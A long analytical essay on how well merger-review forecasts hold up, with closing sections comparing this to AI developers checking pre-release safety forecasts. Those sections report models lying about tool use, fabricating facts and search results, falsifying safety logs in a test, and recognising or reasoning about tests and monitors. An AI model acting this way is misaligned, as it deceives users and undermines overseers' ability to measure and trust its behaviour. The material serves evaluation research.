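Effects on innovation are even harder to study, because the harm may be that a new product never appears. Suppose a company earns $100 million from a drug, and a start-up is developing a rival that would cost another $30 million to finish. If the new drug succeeds, the start-up will earn $70 million from it and the older company's earnings will fall to $40 million. Leaving aside the risk of failure, the project is worth $40 million to the start-up, but the older company would pay up to $60 million to stop it.

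If the older company buys the project for $50 million, both sides gain. It could then finish the new drug and sell it alongside its own. But if the two drugs together would earn $120 million, finishing the new one would add $20 million in earnings and cost $30 million, so the company does better by abandoning it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) is named for purchases like this one, made to stop a future competitor.

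Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of condition in the same way as the project it bought. Projects in overlapping purchases were 23.4% less likely to continue than projects bought by companies with no overlap, although the two groups had followed similar patterns of development before the purchases. They estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year.

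The buyers' motives had to be inferred from what happened to the drugs. The drop in development was concentrated where the buyer faced few competitors and its own patent had years left to run. A wish to protect profits would explain that pattern. A buyer that already sells a similar drug might also be better at spotting a project that won't work, but that wouldn't explain why the drop depended on competition and patent life. The result also held for start-ups with only one drug, so buyers were not just picking the best of several projects.

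The overlapping purchases clustered just below the deal value at which companies must notify the US agencies, while other purchases did not. The agencies often don't review such deals in advance, so they make no forecast of the effects. A study of prices wouldn't find the harm, because the price of the existing drug might stay the same. The loss would be the lower price or better treatment that a competitor might have brought.

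It is less clear whether society would gain from stopping all of these deals. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that removing the deals' effect on development would raise the share of drug projects that continue by more than 4%. But a ban could also lead to fewer new projects, because some people may start drug companies partly in the hope of selling them to a larger one. The study doesn't establish which effect is larger.

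### Questions that the UK authority did not ask

Even when an authority reviews a deal, it may investigate the wrong harm. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority commissioned Lear, an economics consultancy, to review past merger decisions, and published the review in 2019. In the review, *Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets*, Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues assessed whether each decision had been reasonable given the evidence at the time and, separately, how the market had developed since.

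The Office of Fair Trading, which then reviewed mergers in the UK, cleared Facebook's purchase of Instagram in August 2012. It had considered whether the two competed as photo apps, whether Instagram might become a rival social network, and whether Facebook might stop users from posting Instagram photos on other networks. According to Argentesi and colleagues, the most important thing it failed to study was what advertisers want, such as access to people they can't reach elsewhere. When the office cleared Google's purchase of the navigation app Waze the following year, it considered the effect on drivers but not how free maps make money, including from data about where people go.

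The authority saw evidence that Instagram and Waze were growing fast and had promising plans, but gave it little weight because their future was uncertain. UK reviewers normally looked about two years ahead, so even a perfect forecast would have missed Instagram's advertising sales in Britain, which began in 2015, three years after the decision. Young companies are common targets. Nearly 60% of the 299 companies that Google, Facebook and Amazon bought between 2008 and 2018 were no more than four years old.

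By September 2018, Instagram had 26 million UK users, up from 14 million in March 2015. Instagram and Facebook also earned far more advertising revenue per hour of use than their rivals. Argentesi and colleagues still could not tell whether Facebook's purchase of Instagram had done harm. Instagram might have become a strong competitor on its own, or it might have needed Facebook's money and expertise to grow. The high advertising revenue could have come from market power or from better advertising. The FTC later sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over the purchase.

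A mistake in the analysis did not always lead to much harm. When the travel company Priceline bought the comparison site Kayak, the authority assumed that travellers would notice and leave if Kayak favoured Priceline's own sites. Argentesi and colleagues later found signs that Kayak did favour Booking.com, Priceline's main hotel site, but thought the effect on competition was probably small because Kayak had a small market share.

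The evidence on prices is clearer for Amazon's purchase of the online bookseller The Book Depository. Nine weeks after the decision, Amazon's prices were 1.5% higher for a sample of about 7,000 books and 3.1% higher for best-sellers, where the two companies had competed less closely. The smaller increase where competition had been closer is some evidence that the merger did not raise prices, though nine weeks is a short time. Argentesi and colleagues had no data to test whether the choice of books had changed.

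They advise authorities to ask how each business makes money, look further ahead and accept more uncertainty about what a young company might become. They also suggest examining deals with very high prices more closely. A high price shows that the buyer expects a large benefit, but not whether the benefit will come from a better product or from having one less competitor.

### Harms that nobody measures

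The FTC's bibliography lists about 150 merger retrospectives. About 110 of them measured prices and 15 measured quality. Five looked at variety and one at research and development. The list is incomplete and omits studies that don't discuss competition, but those omissions can't explain such a large imbalance. Thirteen of the 15 quality studies cover health care or airlines, where the US government publishes figures on performance. Even there, researchers can study only what has been recorded. Beaulieu and colleagues could study treatments only for mergers up to 2011, because the data were patchy after 2014.

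Merger reviewers, like the researchers who later check their forecasts, can quantify a price rise more easily than a lost invention. The forecasts reviewers make most often are therefore also the easiest to check. A good record on prices would be little evidence of how well agencies foresee other kinds of harm. The shortage of studies showing harm to innovation also doesn't mean that such harm is rare.

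The same problem affects some possible harms from AI. A developer can count how often a model gives dangerous instructions in a test, but there is no agreed way to measure whether people have become too dependent on a chatbot or whether AI has made public debate worse. If a developer predicts that a model will cause neither harm, nobody can check the prediction, and years without a recorded failure would be weak evidence that it was right. Heavy use alone would not show dependence, since people may also use a chatbot heavily because it helps them. Beaulieu and colleagues could compare hospitals because Medicare had collected the same information about all of them for years before the mergers. To make a forecast about dependence checkable, a developer would have to choose a measure and start collecting data before release, both from likely users and from a comparable group unlikely to use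 the model.

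## Blocked and amended mergers

If a merger never happens, nobody can check a forecast of its effects, even on something as measurable as prices. When an agency blocks a merger because it expects an 8% price rise, later prices show only what happened without the merger. The merger might have raised prices by 8%, left them unchanged or cut them.

Difference-in-differences doesn't help with blocked mergers, because it estimates what prices would have been without a merger, and the researcher needs to know what they would have been with one. Mariuzzo and colleagues found two European studies of blocked mergers, both based on simulation. One estimated that blocking Volvo's purchase of the truck maker Scania avoided a 5% price rise, and the other estimated that blocking a merger of the British brewers Bass and Carlsberg-Tetley avoided a 56% rise. Both estimates support the decision to block. But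 a simulation that leaves out cost savings never predicts a price fall, so it is a poor way to identify harmless mergers that were blocked.

American courts sometimes provide a better test by allowing a merger that an agency tried to stop. If prices then stay level or fall, the agency was probably wrong to predict harm. The best-known examples are the hospital mergers that went ahead after the FTC lost in court, and later price studies mostly supported the FTC's position. Judges presumably allow the mergers with the weakest evidence against them, so a few harmless ones wouldn't show that the blocked mergers would have been harmless too.

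Other mergers leave no record. Berkeley Policy Institute's *What do the numbers reveal on whether merger policy is 'too permissive'* summarises an article by Selcukhan Unekbas and four co-authors, who point out that strict enforcement leads companies to redesign some deals and never propose others. Some of these deals would have helped customers and some would have hurt them. The low false alarm rate for consumer goods mergers is an estimate from a model of how agencies decide, and no one has observed it directly.

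### JetBlue and Spirit

Spirit Airlines pioneered very low basic fares in the United States. In July 2022 JetBlue, which had higher costs and higher fares, outbid the low-fare airline Frontier for Spirit. The Department of Justice sued, and in January 2024 Judge William Young blocked the merger after a 17-day trial. Spirit filed for bankruptcy that November and again in August 2025. It shut down on 2 May 2026, eliminating roughly 17,000 jobs.

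The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a think tank that is sceptical of tougher merger enforcement, has published several articles that treat the block as a harmful mistake. In *False Positives, Real Casualties*, published on the centre's blog, Truth on the Market, the law professor Jonathan Barnett uses the block to argue that stopping good mergers usually does more harm than allowing bad ones, partly because competition wears away inefficient practices over time. But competition doesn't always wear away price rises. After the worst of the consumer goods mergers, prices rose again about a year later.

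Abbott (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument in *The Case of the Vanishing Competitor*. He accepts that passengers on some routes would have paid more, but argues that Spirit's Airbus planes would have let JetBlue grow quickly into a serious rival to American, Delta, United and Southwest, which control about three-quarters of the domestic market. An airline can't easily grow that fast by itself, because planes, pilots and airport slots are scarce. Spirit's assets are now going to different buyers, none of whom is likely to rebuild its network of cheap flights, so in his view passengers have lost Spirit without gaining a stronger JetBlue.

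Rose (2026), a former head of economics at the Antitrust Division, argued the opposite to a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Professor Nancy L. Rose*, saying that the block kept Spirit flying for at least two years longer than the merger would have. JetBlue planned to remove seats from Spirit's planes and charge its own higher fares, and its financial model assumed fare increases of 30%. The airlines competed directly on 54 nonstop routes, and Spirit also held down fares on many others, including for people who never flew with it.

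Abbott and Rose agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Neither thinks Spirit would still be selling cheap tickets if the merger had gone ahead. Abbott accepts that some fares would have risen, but thinks the benefits on other routes would have outweighed the harm. Judge Young accepted that a larger JetBlue would put pressure on the biggest airlines, but ruled that this couldn't justify a substantial loss of competition in any one market. A more accurate forecast of JetBlue's growth therefore probably wouldn't have changed the decision.

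Rose and Abbott differ mainly in what they compare. Rose compares the 27 months after the ruling with the same months without Spirit. Abbott is more concerned with the years that follow, and compares them with years in which a larger JetBlue competes across the country. As an invented example, suppose Spirit saved passengers $100 million a month until it closed, or $2.7 billion in total. If a larger JetBlue would have saved them $25 million a month from January 2024, it would have taken until early 2033 to match that total. At $50 million a month, it would have taken until mid-2028. If the merged airline had also collapsed, its savings might never have reached $2.7 billion.

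That last possibility is real, because the merged airline would have faced the same jump in fuel prices that put Spirit out of business. In March 2026, Spirit and its bondholders had agreed on a restructuring plan that would have kept it operating. Then the war with Iran made jet fuel much more expensive, and Spirit couldn't raise the extra money it needed.

It's also unclear whether the court should have foreseen Spirit's collapse. Moore (2026), one of the government's lawyers on the case, recalls in *I litigated the JetBlue-Spirit merger* that nobody, including the two airlines, suggested at the time that Spirit would go out of business without the deal. Spirit's executives testified that they had a plan to return to profit. American law allows an otherwise harmful merger if the target is about to fail, has little hope of reorganising and can't find a less harmful buyer, but the airlines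 didn't use this defence. Rose concludes that Spirit probably didn't meet these conditions. The airlines' silence is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because an airline that tells a court it is about to fail may scare off its lenders and passengers.

Rose also notes that Spirit's shares traded at about $8 after the ruling, which suggests that investors still saw value in the company. But a share with an even chance of being worth $16 or nothing is also worth about $8, so the price doesn't rule out a high risk of failure. Spirit's bond prices during the trial would be a better guide to that risk, since lenders care mostly about whether a company can pay its debts.

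Neither reading fully accounts for Frontier's competing offer. Spirit's board preferred it and warned shareholders in 2022 that JetBlue's offer had no realistic chance of approval. The shareholders chose JetBlue's higher bid anyway. Rose thinks that Spirit and Frontier together might have become a more effective competitor, although Abbott points out that they competed closely with each other. Rose also argues that the 19 months Spirit spent waiting for a decision probably weakened it. If so, the failed bid caused some of the damage, and Spirit's record after the block doesn't show how it would have done without JetBlue's offer.

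Economists could narrow the disagreement by comparing fares on Spirit's former routes with fares on similar routes that it never flew, where fuel costs would have risen too. A large and lasting difference would support Rose's claim that the two extra years were valuable, but it would probably overstate the effect of the merger, because JetBlue would have kept many of Spirit's planes flying. The company that runs Greyhound and FlixBus reported 30% more passengers than a year earlier on the bus routes that overlapped with Spirit's flights, an early sign that some passengers have struggled to replace Spirit. Higher fuel prices may explain part of that increase, since they raise other airlines' fares as well.

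To test Abbott's claim, economists would need to know how much the big airlines cut fares in the past when JetBlue entered a route, and how many new routes the merged airline could have afforded to fly. The result would still be an estimate, but it would replace the general argument about scale with a number others could check.

Amazon's failed attempt to buy iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, raises the same problem. European and American regulators opposed the deal, partly because they feared that Amazon would combine its own data with Roomba's maps of people's homes, according to *Blocked, Bankrupt, and Bought Abroad* in the University of Miami Law Review. iRobot later went bankrupt and passed to a foreign buyer. The technology trade association CCIA argues in *iRobot's Collapse Serves as a Warning Against Anti-Consumer Competition Policy* that the regulators weakened competition,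 and notes that Chinese companies now make about 70% of smart vacuums sold worldwide. But that figure alone doesn't show how much difference Amazon could have made, and nobody will learn what Amazon would have done with the maps.

iRobot and Spirit are two of the four cases that Barnett discusses, according to Berkeley Policy Institute's *Antitrust Analysis from Professor Jonathan Barnett on Recent Cases*. Four cases can show that opposing a merger may turn out badly, but not how often it does. For that, someone would have to follow every company whose sale the regulators stopped, including those that did well afterwards.

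### Warnings about mergers that went ahead

ICLE also published *Doomsday Mergers* in March 2023, while the US agencies were preparing their stricter guidelines. In it, Brian Albrecht, Dirk Auer, Eric Fruits and Geoffrey Manne review six well-known mergers that went ahead despite public warnings. They chose the deals using public statements by people who wanted tougher enforcement, and they call the selection "somewhat arbitrary" and their assessment "necessarily casual".

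Critics had warned against four of the deals at the time.

| Deal | Warning | Outcome reported by ICLE |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Whole Foods | Amazon would dominate groceries | Whole Foods' market share barely changed |
| AB InBev and SABMiller | Craft brewers would suffer | The average US market had 11% more craft brewers four years later |
| Bayer and Monsanto | Farmers would pay more for seed | Seed prices stayed roughly constant |
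| Google and Fitbit | Google would gain power in advertising | Its share of online advertising fell from 34.7% to 28.8% |

The worst predictions clearly failed. But a before-and-after comparison could easily miss a smaller harm, such as a 5% price rise. Seed prices might have fallen without the merger, as the ICLE team acknowledges, and Google's share might have fallen further without Fitbit. In a press release about the paper, ICLE (2023) also mentions that Bayer's shares had lost more than half their value. That loss is weak evidence of how the merger affected farmers, because a company can gain market power and still have paid too much for it.

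Studies of beer mergers show why the method matters. ICLE reports that prices didn't rise on average after a wave of brewing mergers that ended with the AB InBev deal, although some beers became more expensive. Rose cites a careful study by the economists Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg of an earlier deal, the 2008 joint venture between Miller and Coors. The venture cut costs, but the study found that it also helped the new company and its largest rival keep prices high.

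The other two deals, Facebook's purchase of Instagram and Ticketmaster's merger with Live Nation, drew little criticism at the time, so they can't show whether warnings are reliable. ICLE saw little sense that the Ticketmaster deal had hurt consumers. In April 2026 a jury found for a group of states on every claim in their monopolisation case against the merged company. The case was about the company's conduct and doesn't prove that the merger caused the harm, but ICLE's conclusion now looks premature.

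The sample includes only warnings about mergers that went ahead. If the agencies agreed with a critic and blocked the merger, nobody could check the warning. The paper is therefore decent evidence that some public critics exaggerate, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the agencies block the right mergers.

### How well remedies work

An agency can accept a remedy instead of blocking a merger. Usually the companies sell some shops, brands or factories to a buyer that is supposed to replace the lost competition. The US agencies have returned to this approach, and Chambers counts settlements in at least 12 merger investigations under the current administration by July 2026.

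The FTC (2017) reviewed the remedies in all 89 of its merger orders from 2006 to 2012. For 50 of them, staff interviewed people in the industry and collected seven years of sales data from the main competitors. They counted a remedy as a success if competition stayed at its old level or returned to it within two to three years. Of these remedies, 69% succeeded, 14% were "qualified successes" because competition took longer to recover, and about one in six failed.

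Success depended on what the companies sold. Every sale of an ongoing business worked. Sales of selected assets, such as a product without the organisation behind it, usually worked, but not always. Remedies for vertical mergers, which join a supplier and its customer, also met their goals. These results come from the FTC's evaluation of its own remedies, as a law firm noted in the title of its summary, *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies* (2017), although the FTC did publish its failures.

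The FTC reviewed supermarket orders separately from those 50, mainly by sending questionnaires to the companies that had bought the shops. In *Antitrust on Aisle Five*, Dong, Koh and colleagues (2026) used government employment records to follow 448 of the 601 supermarkets sold under FTC orders since 1990. They compared each with ten others of similar size and age that were outside the local area and unconnected to the merging firms.

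Over five years, the closure rate was on average 17 percentage points higher at the divested shops than at the others. Employment at the divested shops that stayed open was 17% lower. Together these effects account for a fall of about 31% in total employment, since 0.83 × 0.83 is about 0.69. Sales fell by 20% to 30% in the two mergers with detailed company data.

Employment doesn't directly measure competition, but a shop that has closed no longer competes. The results also fit the merging companies' incentives, since these companies usually propose which shops to sell and to whom, and then have to compete with the buyer. In the company data, the divested shops had lower sales and profit margins than nearby shops that the companies kept. In one merger with several buyers, sales at shops that went to smaller buyers were still down by about a third ten years later, while sales at shops that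 went to larger buyers rose. Some of the weaker shops might have declined under any owner, but if so, selling them was a poor remedy.

The best-known failure is Haggen, a small chain that bought shops when Albertsons merged with Safeway. ICLE's *Merger Divestitures*, which otherwise defends such remedies, recounts that Haggen soon collapsed and by 2016 had sold its last 29 shops back to Albertsons. When Kroger later tried to buy Albertsons, the companies offered to sell 413 shops to a wholesaler. The FTC and a group of states sued anyway, partly because they doubted the wholesaler could run the shops well, and won an injunction.

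Dong and colleagues caution that supermarkets may be an unusually hard case for divestiture, because a buyer also needs good distribution and its own store brands. Most studies of single divestitures in other industries have found that they preserved competition. But generic drug markets had fewer competitors two to four years after divestitures than similar markets did, and their prices were an estimated 2% to 6% higher, though the price difference could have been due to chance.

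The European price studies make remedies look better than they are. On average, prices didn't rise after mergers with remedies and rose by 5.1% after mergers without them, but leaving out the Swedish painkiller merger reduces that increase to 0.8%.

Comparing the two groups can also make remedies look worse than they are, because agencies usually demand remedies for the riskier mergers. *Fixing the Fix* (Moss, 2024) cites a study in which prices rose about as much after mergers with divestitures as after mergers without remedies, and treats this as a sign of failure. But if the riskier mergers would have raised prices by 10% and the remedies cut the rise to 5%, prices could still rise as much as they did after safer mergers that the agencies left alone.

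There is less evidence on promises about conduct. Kwoka's average for them came from only four mergers, and the European collection contains just one. Live Nation and Ticketmaster merged in 2010 under such promises, and the jury's verdict 16 years later suggests that the promises didn't restrain the company enough. A company that makes such a promise still has the same reasons to raise prices or exclude rivals, so someone has to keep watching it. A sale to a capable buyer instead creates a competitor with its own reasons to compete for customers.

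Unlike a blocked merger, a merger with a remedy lets economists observe what happens to prices afterward. If prices stay level, either the remedy worked or the merger didn't need one. Economists can sometimes tell which is true in the United Kingdom, where companies can merge before the authority finishes its review. Prices between the merger and the remedy then give some idea of what the merger would have done without the remedy.

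### AI models held back or released in stages

An AI developer that withholds a model because it might help hackers can't observe what would have happened if it had released the model, just as an agency that blocks a merger can't observe the merger's effects. If the developer delays the model and nothing goes wrong after release, the delay may have given people time to fix their software, or it may have been unnecessary. A competitor's release of a similar model would give a rough comparison, much like a merger that a court allowed over an agency's objection. A developer can also learn from releasing the model to a small group first and pausing if problems appear. But vetted users may behave better than the public, and a small trial can miss rare harms. If one user in 100,000 would cause serious harm, a trial with 1,000 typical users would have about a 99% chance of finding nothing, while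 a release to 100 million people would lead to about 1,000 cases.

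## AI forecasts checked after release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to write fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the next nine months, and when it published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That didn't settle whether OpenAI had overestimated the risk, partly because it had never said how much misuse it expected.

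OpenAI's newer forecasts are easier to check. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, and then counted how often it did. Their study, which OpenAI announced in June 2026, is the nearest AI equivalent of a merger retrospective. It is better than most retrospectives in that it compares the forecasters' own predictions with what happened.

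### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers usually test a new model on prompts they have chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's regular set, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which its earlier models gave poor answers. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, OpenAI acknowledges that the error rates don't represent average use. Suppose a model fails on 20% of hard prompts. If one real message in 1,000 is that hard, the model will fail on about one message in 5,000. If only one in 100,000 is that hard, it will fail on about one in 500,000.

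In deployment simulation, researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove information that could identify the users. In each conversation, they pick one of the user's messages, delete everything after it, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. For example, if a user asked for a city's population and then asked the model to work out the population density, the researchers could keep both requests and the first answer, and have the unreleased model answer the second request.

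Other AI models then read the new replies. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehavior not yet tracked. For each kind already tracked, a grader (a model with fixed instructions for recognising that behavior) checks every reply. If the grader flags 25 replies out of 100,000, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

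OpenAI can run the model itself, so it needs no theory of behavior, unlike an economist who simulates a merger. But it has to assume people will ask the new model roughly what they asked the old one. It also simulates only one reply, although in real use a different reply would change what the user writes next. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

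Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, the model whose behavior they wanted to forecast, and the rest were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, coding sessions and any conversation with an attached file, so the results may not hold for those uses.

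Eleven of the 20 behaviors involve content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment, praise for extremists, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine involve deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

### A revision after release

OpenAI registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before releasing the model. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the actual rates until the next day. The main analysis uses the April forecasts, which were blind but didn't exist when OpenAI decided to release GPT-5.4.

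The original forecasts were less convincing than the revised ones. They beat estimates based on Challenging Prompts by a margin that chance alone would produce about 13% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the revised forecasts. The team then found two mistakes in the numbers it was comparing its forecasts with. Both had made deployment simulation look better than it was, and correcting one raised the 0.6% to 4.7%. Williams and colleagues say the 4.7% result should not count as confirming their hypothesis, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

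The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retroactive. OpenAI could already measure how those models had behaved, so success in forecasting them is weaker evidence than success in forecasting GPT-5.4.

### Would the behavior become more or less common?

In the study's best-known result, deployment simulation correctly predicted whether a behavior would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. Those figures cover only behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The full comparison includes 27 predictions, one for each of nine kinds of prohibited content in each of three releases.

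| Change in the actual rate | Number of cases | Deployment simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

Large changes deserve the most attention, but a developer can't know before release which changes will be large. The bottom row is therefore a better guide to how much to trust a new prediction. Only four of the 13 large changes came from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts.

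Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts involved extremist content. Every model had scored perfectly on those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, while the rate in real use rose, fell and rose again. It seems fair to count these as failures, because a test that every model passes can't predict a change. Without those three cases, the scores for large changes would be 9 out of 10 for deployment simulation and 7 out of 10 for Challenging Prompts.

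Deployment simulation also works for behaviors that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover. When Williams and colleagues included those behaviors, it correctly predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time.

### How close were the predicted rates?

The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

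| Behavior | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. It was 21 times as common as predicted.

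The median error of 1.5 is about the same as the simplest forecast, that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2, would have had for the 20 behaviors. The worst error of that simple forecast would have been a factor of about 5. The strong correlation between predicted and actual rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across all three releases) is also less impressive because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others, so even last year's rates would correlate well with this year's.

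Deployment simulation came closer than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviors. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 whose rate had changed less. The team had predicted that its method would do better on average, using a score that penalizes a forecast more heavily the less likely it made the actual count. The method did slightly worse, but would have done better without its bad forecast for fabricated facts.

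A no-change forecast can never identify a new problem, though. Deployment simulation did predict that lying about tools would triple, which anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have wanted to know. But it did not predict a doubling for any of the four other behaviors that at least doubled in frequency. It forecast modest increases in hate and extremist content, and decreases in calculator hacking and in replies that encourage emotional dependence on the chatbot.

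For prohibited content, 8 of the 11 forecasts were too low. Forecasts from simulations of consumer goods mergers were usually too high. A developer could correct for a steady bias, but one blind test on one model isn't enough to show that the bias is steady.

### Imperfect simulation and changing users

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. After release, OpenAI can separate these two sources of error by replaying conversations people had with the new model.

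Suppose GPT-5.4 misbehaves 30 times per 100,000 replies in real use. When the researchers replay conversations that people had with GPT-5.4, the simulated rate is 20. These conversations come from the right users, so the simulation itself must be off by a factor of 1.5. When they replay older conversations with GPT-5.2, the simulated rate is 25, so using older conversations changes the result by a factor of 1.25. The first error lowers the rate and the second raises it, so they partly cancel, and the original forecast of 25 is off by a factor of only 1.2.

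In the actual study, the largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median simulation error for prohibited content was down to a factor of 1.2, although that excludes error from changes in what people ask.

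Weinberg and Hosken made a similar check by repeating their syrup simulations with post-merger sales data. But because nobody can rerun a merger, they could not test the rest of their model as directly as OpenAI can.

Changes among users hurt the forecasts less than one might expect, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products. If a new model can book flights or run for a day without supervision, people will give it tasks that don't appear in any earlier conversation. Williams and colleagues say their results provide no evidence about such jumps in capability.

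Misbehavior rates varied from week to week even while the same model was in use. For the typical behavior, they varied more during one model's period of use than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI updating the standing instructions it gives the model. The study used conversations from long periods, and the researchers now think the most recent conversations would have worked better.

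### Replaying work that involves tools

The simulation is hardest to get right when a model acts on something outside the conversation, such as a website or a folder of code. Search results change from day to day. And if an unreleased coding agent can delete files on a live system, testing it may cause the harm the developer wants to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed an AI judge pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. At first the judge picked the simulated session as real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool responses, and read-only network access. With these additions, the judge picked the simulated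 session 49.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Misbehavior may not be equally common in replayed and real sessions, even if a judge can't tell them apart. Reassuringly, when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own sessions, misbehavior rates were roughly the same as in real use. The study also forecasts how GPT-5.5 would behave in these sessions but does not compare the forecast with what GPT-5.5 later did.

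### Forecasts that nobody could score

OpenAI published more forecasts in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* in April 2026. It called the method experimental and said the estimates sometimes had significant biases. By July, according to the GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI had changed its simulation too much to compare the April forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's actual rates. It said it would prioritize making that comparison possible in future.

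In April OpenAI estimated that 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would violate its harassment policy. In July it estimated 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next family. But it found no significant difference in harassment between simulations of the two models, which suggests that most of the sixfold drop came from a change in how OpenAI counts violations.

A developer that improves its forecasting method with every release will never build up a track record unless it also keeps the old version running long enough to score the old forecasts. Merger researchers can at least return to a price series decades later.

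The July report contains forecasts that OpenAI could score. It compared one simulation with another to cancel out any steady bias, and forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much prohibited content as GPT-5.5 overall, but 40% more prohibited sexual content and about 40% fewer harmful responses about mental health. The report counted only those two changes as statistically significant, using a test with a false positive rate of up to 10% in each category. Across ten categories, that could produce one false positive on average, so at least one of the two predictions may be noise.

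A good score would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI uses the same graders to produce the forecast and measure the outcome. If a grader misses half of all lies about tools, it will probably miss about half in both the simulation and real use. The forecast would look perfect even though the true rate was twice as high. OpenAI had checked the graders in earlier work, but detecting deception often depends on reading the model's written reasoning, and future models may reveal less there. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week outside review, agreed in November 2026, of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behavior.

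The graders also count prohibited replies rather than the people hurt by them. A price rise always costs customers money, but a prohibited reply may do nothing or may contribute to a disaster. One set of usable instructions for making a weapon could do more harm than thousands of insults.

### Models that can recognise a test

A test is a poor forecast if the model behaves differently during it than in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, or its tendency to take this into account. Williams and colleagues measured the ability by asking GPT-5.2 whether each transcript of its own work came from real use or from a test.

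GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the simulated conversations and between 98.9% and 100% of each traditional test set. The traditional sets ranged from mathematics competitions to scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, and were easy to spot because they contained exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out ChatGPT or asking for help with schoolwork.

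The match between 5.4% and 5.1% isn't very surprising, since a simulated conversation is a real one with a different last reply, but it does show that the replay adds no obvious clue. When nobody asked about tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, in only 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests.

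This tendency can grow without anyone intending it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a stage of training that aimed only to make o3, an earlier OpenAI model, more capable. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was probably being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also studied a broader habit they call metagaming, any reasoning about how someone outside the task might grade or monitor the model.

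In one of their tests, which tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7% between the end of that stage and the finished model. Falsification and other misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing its suspicions down, so a low rate of stated awareness is only limited reassurance.

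*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models acting as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, although one might expect a model that notices a test to behave better than usual, so that tests would miss problems. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

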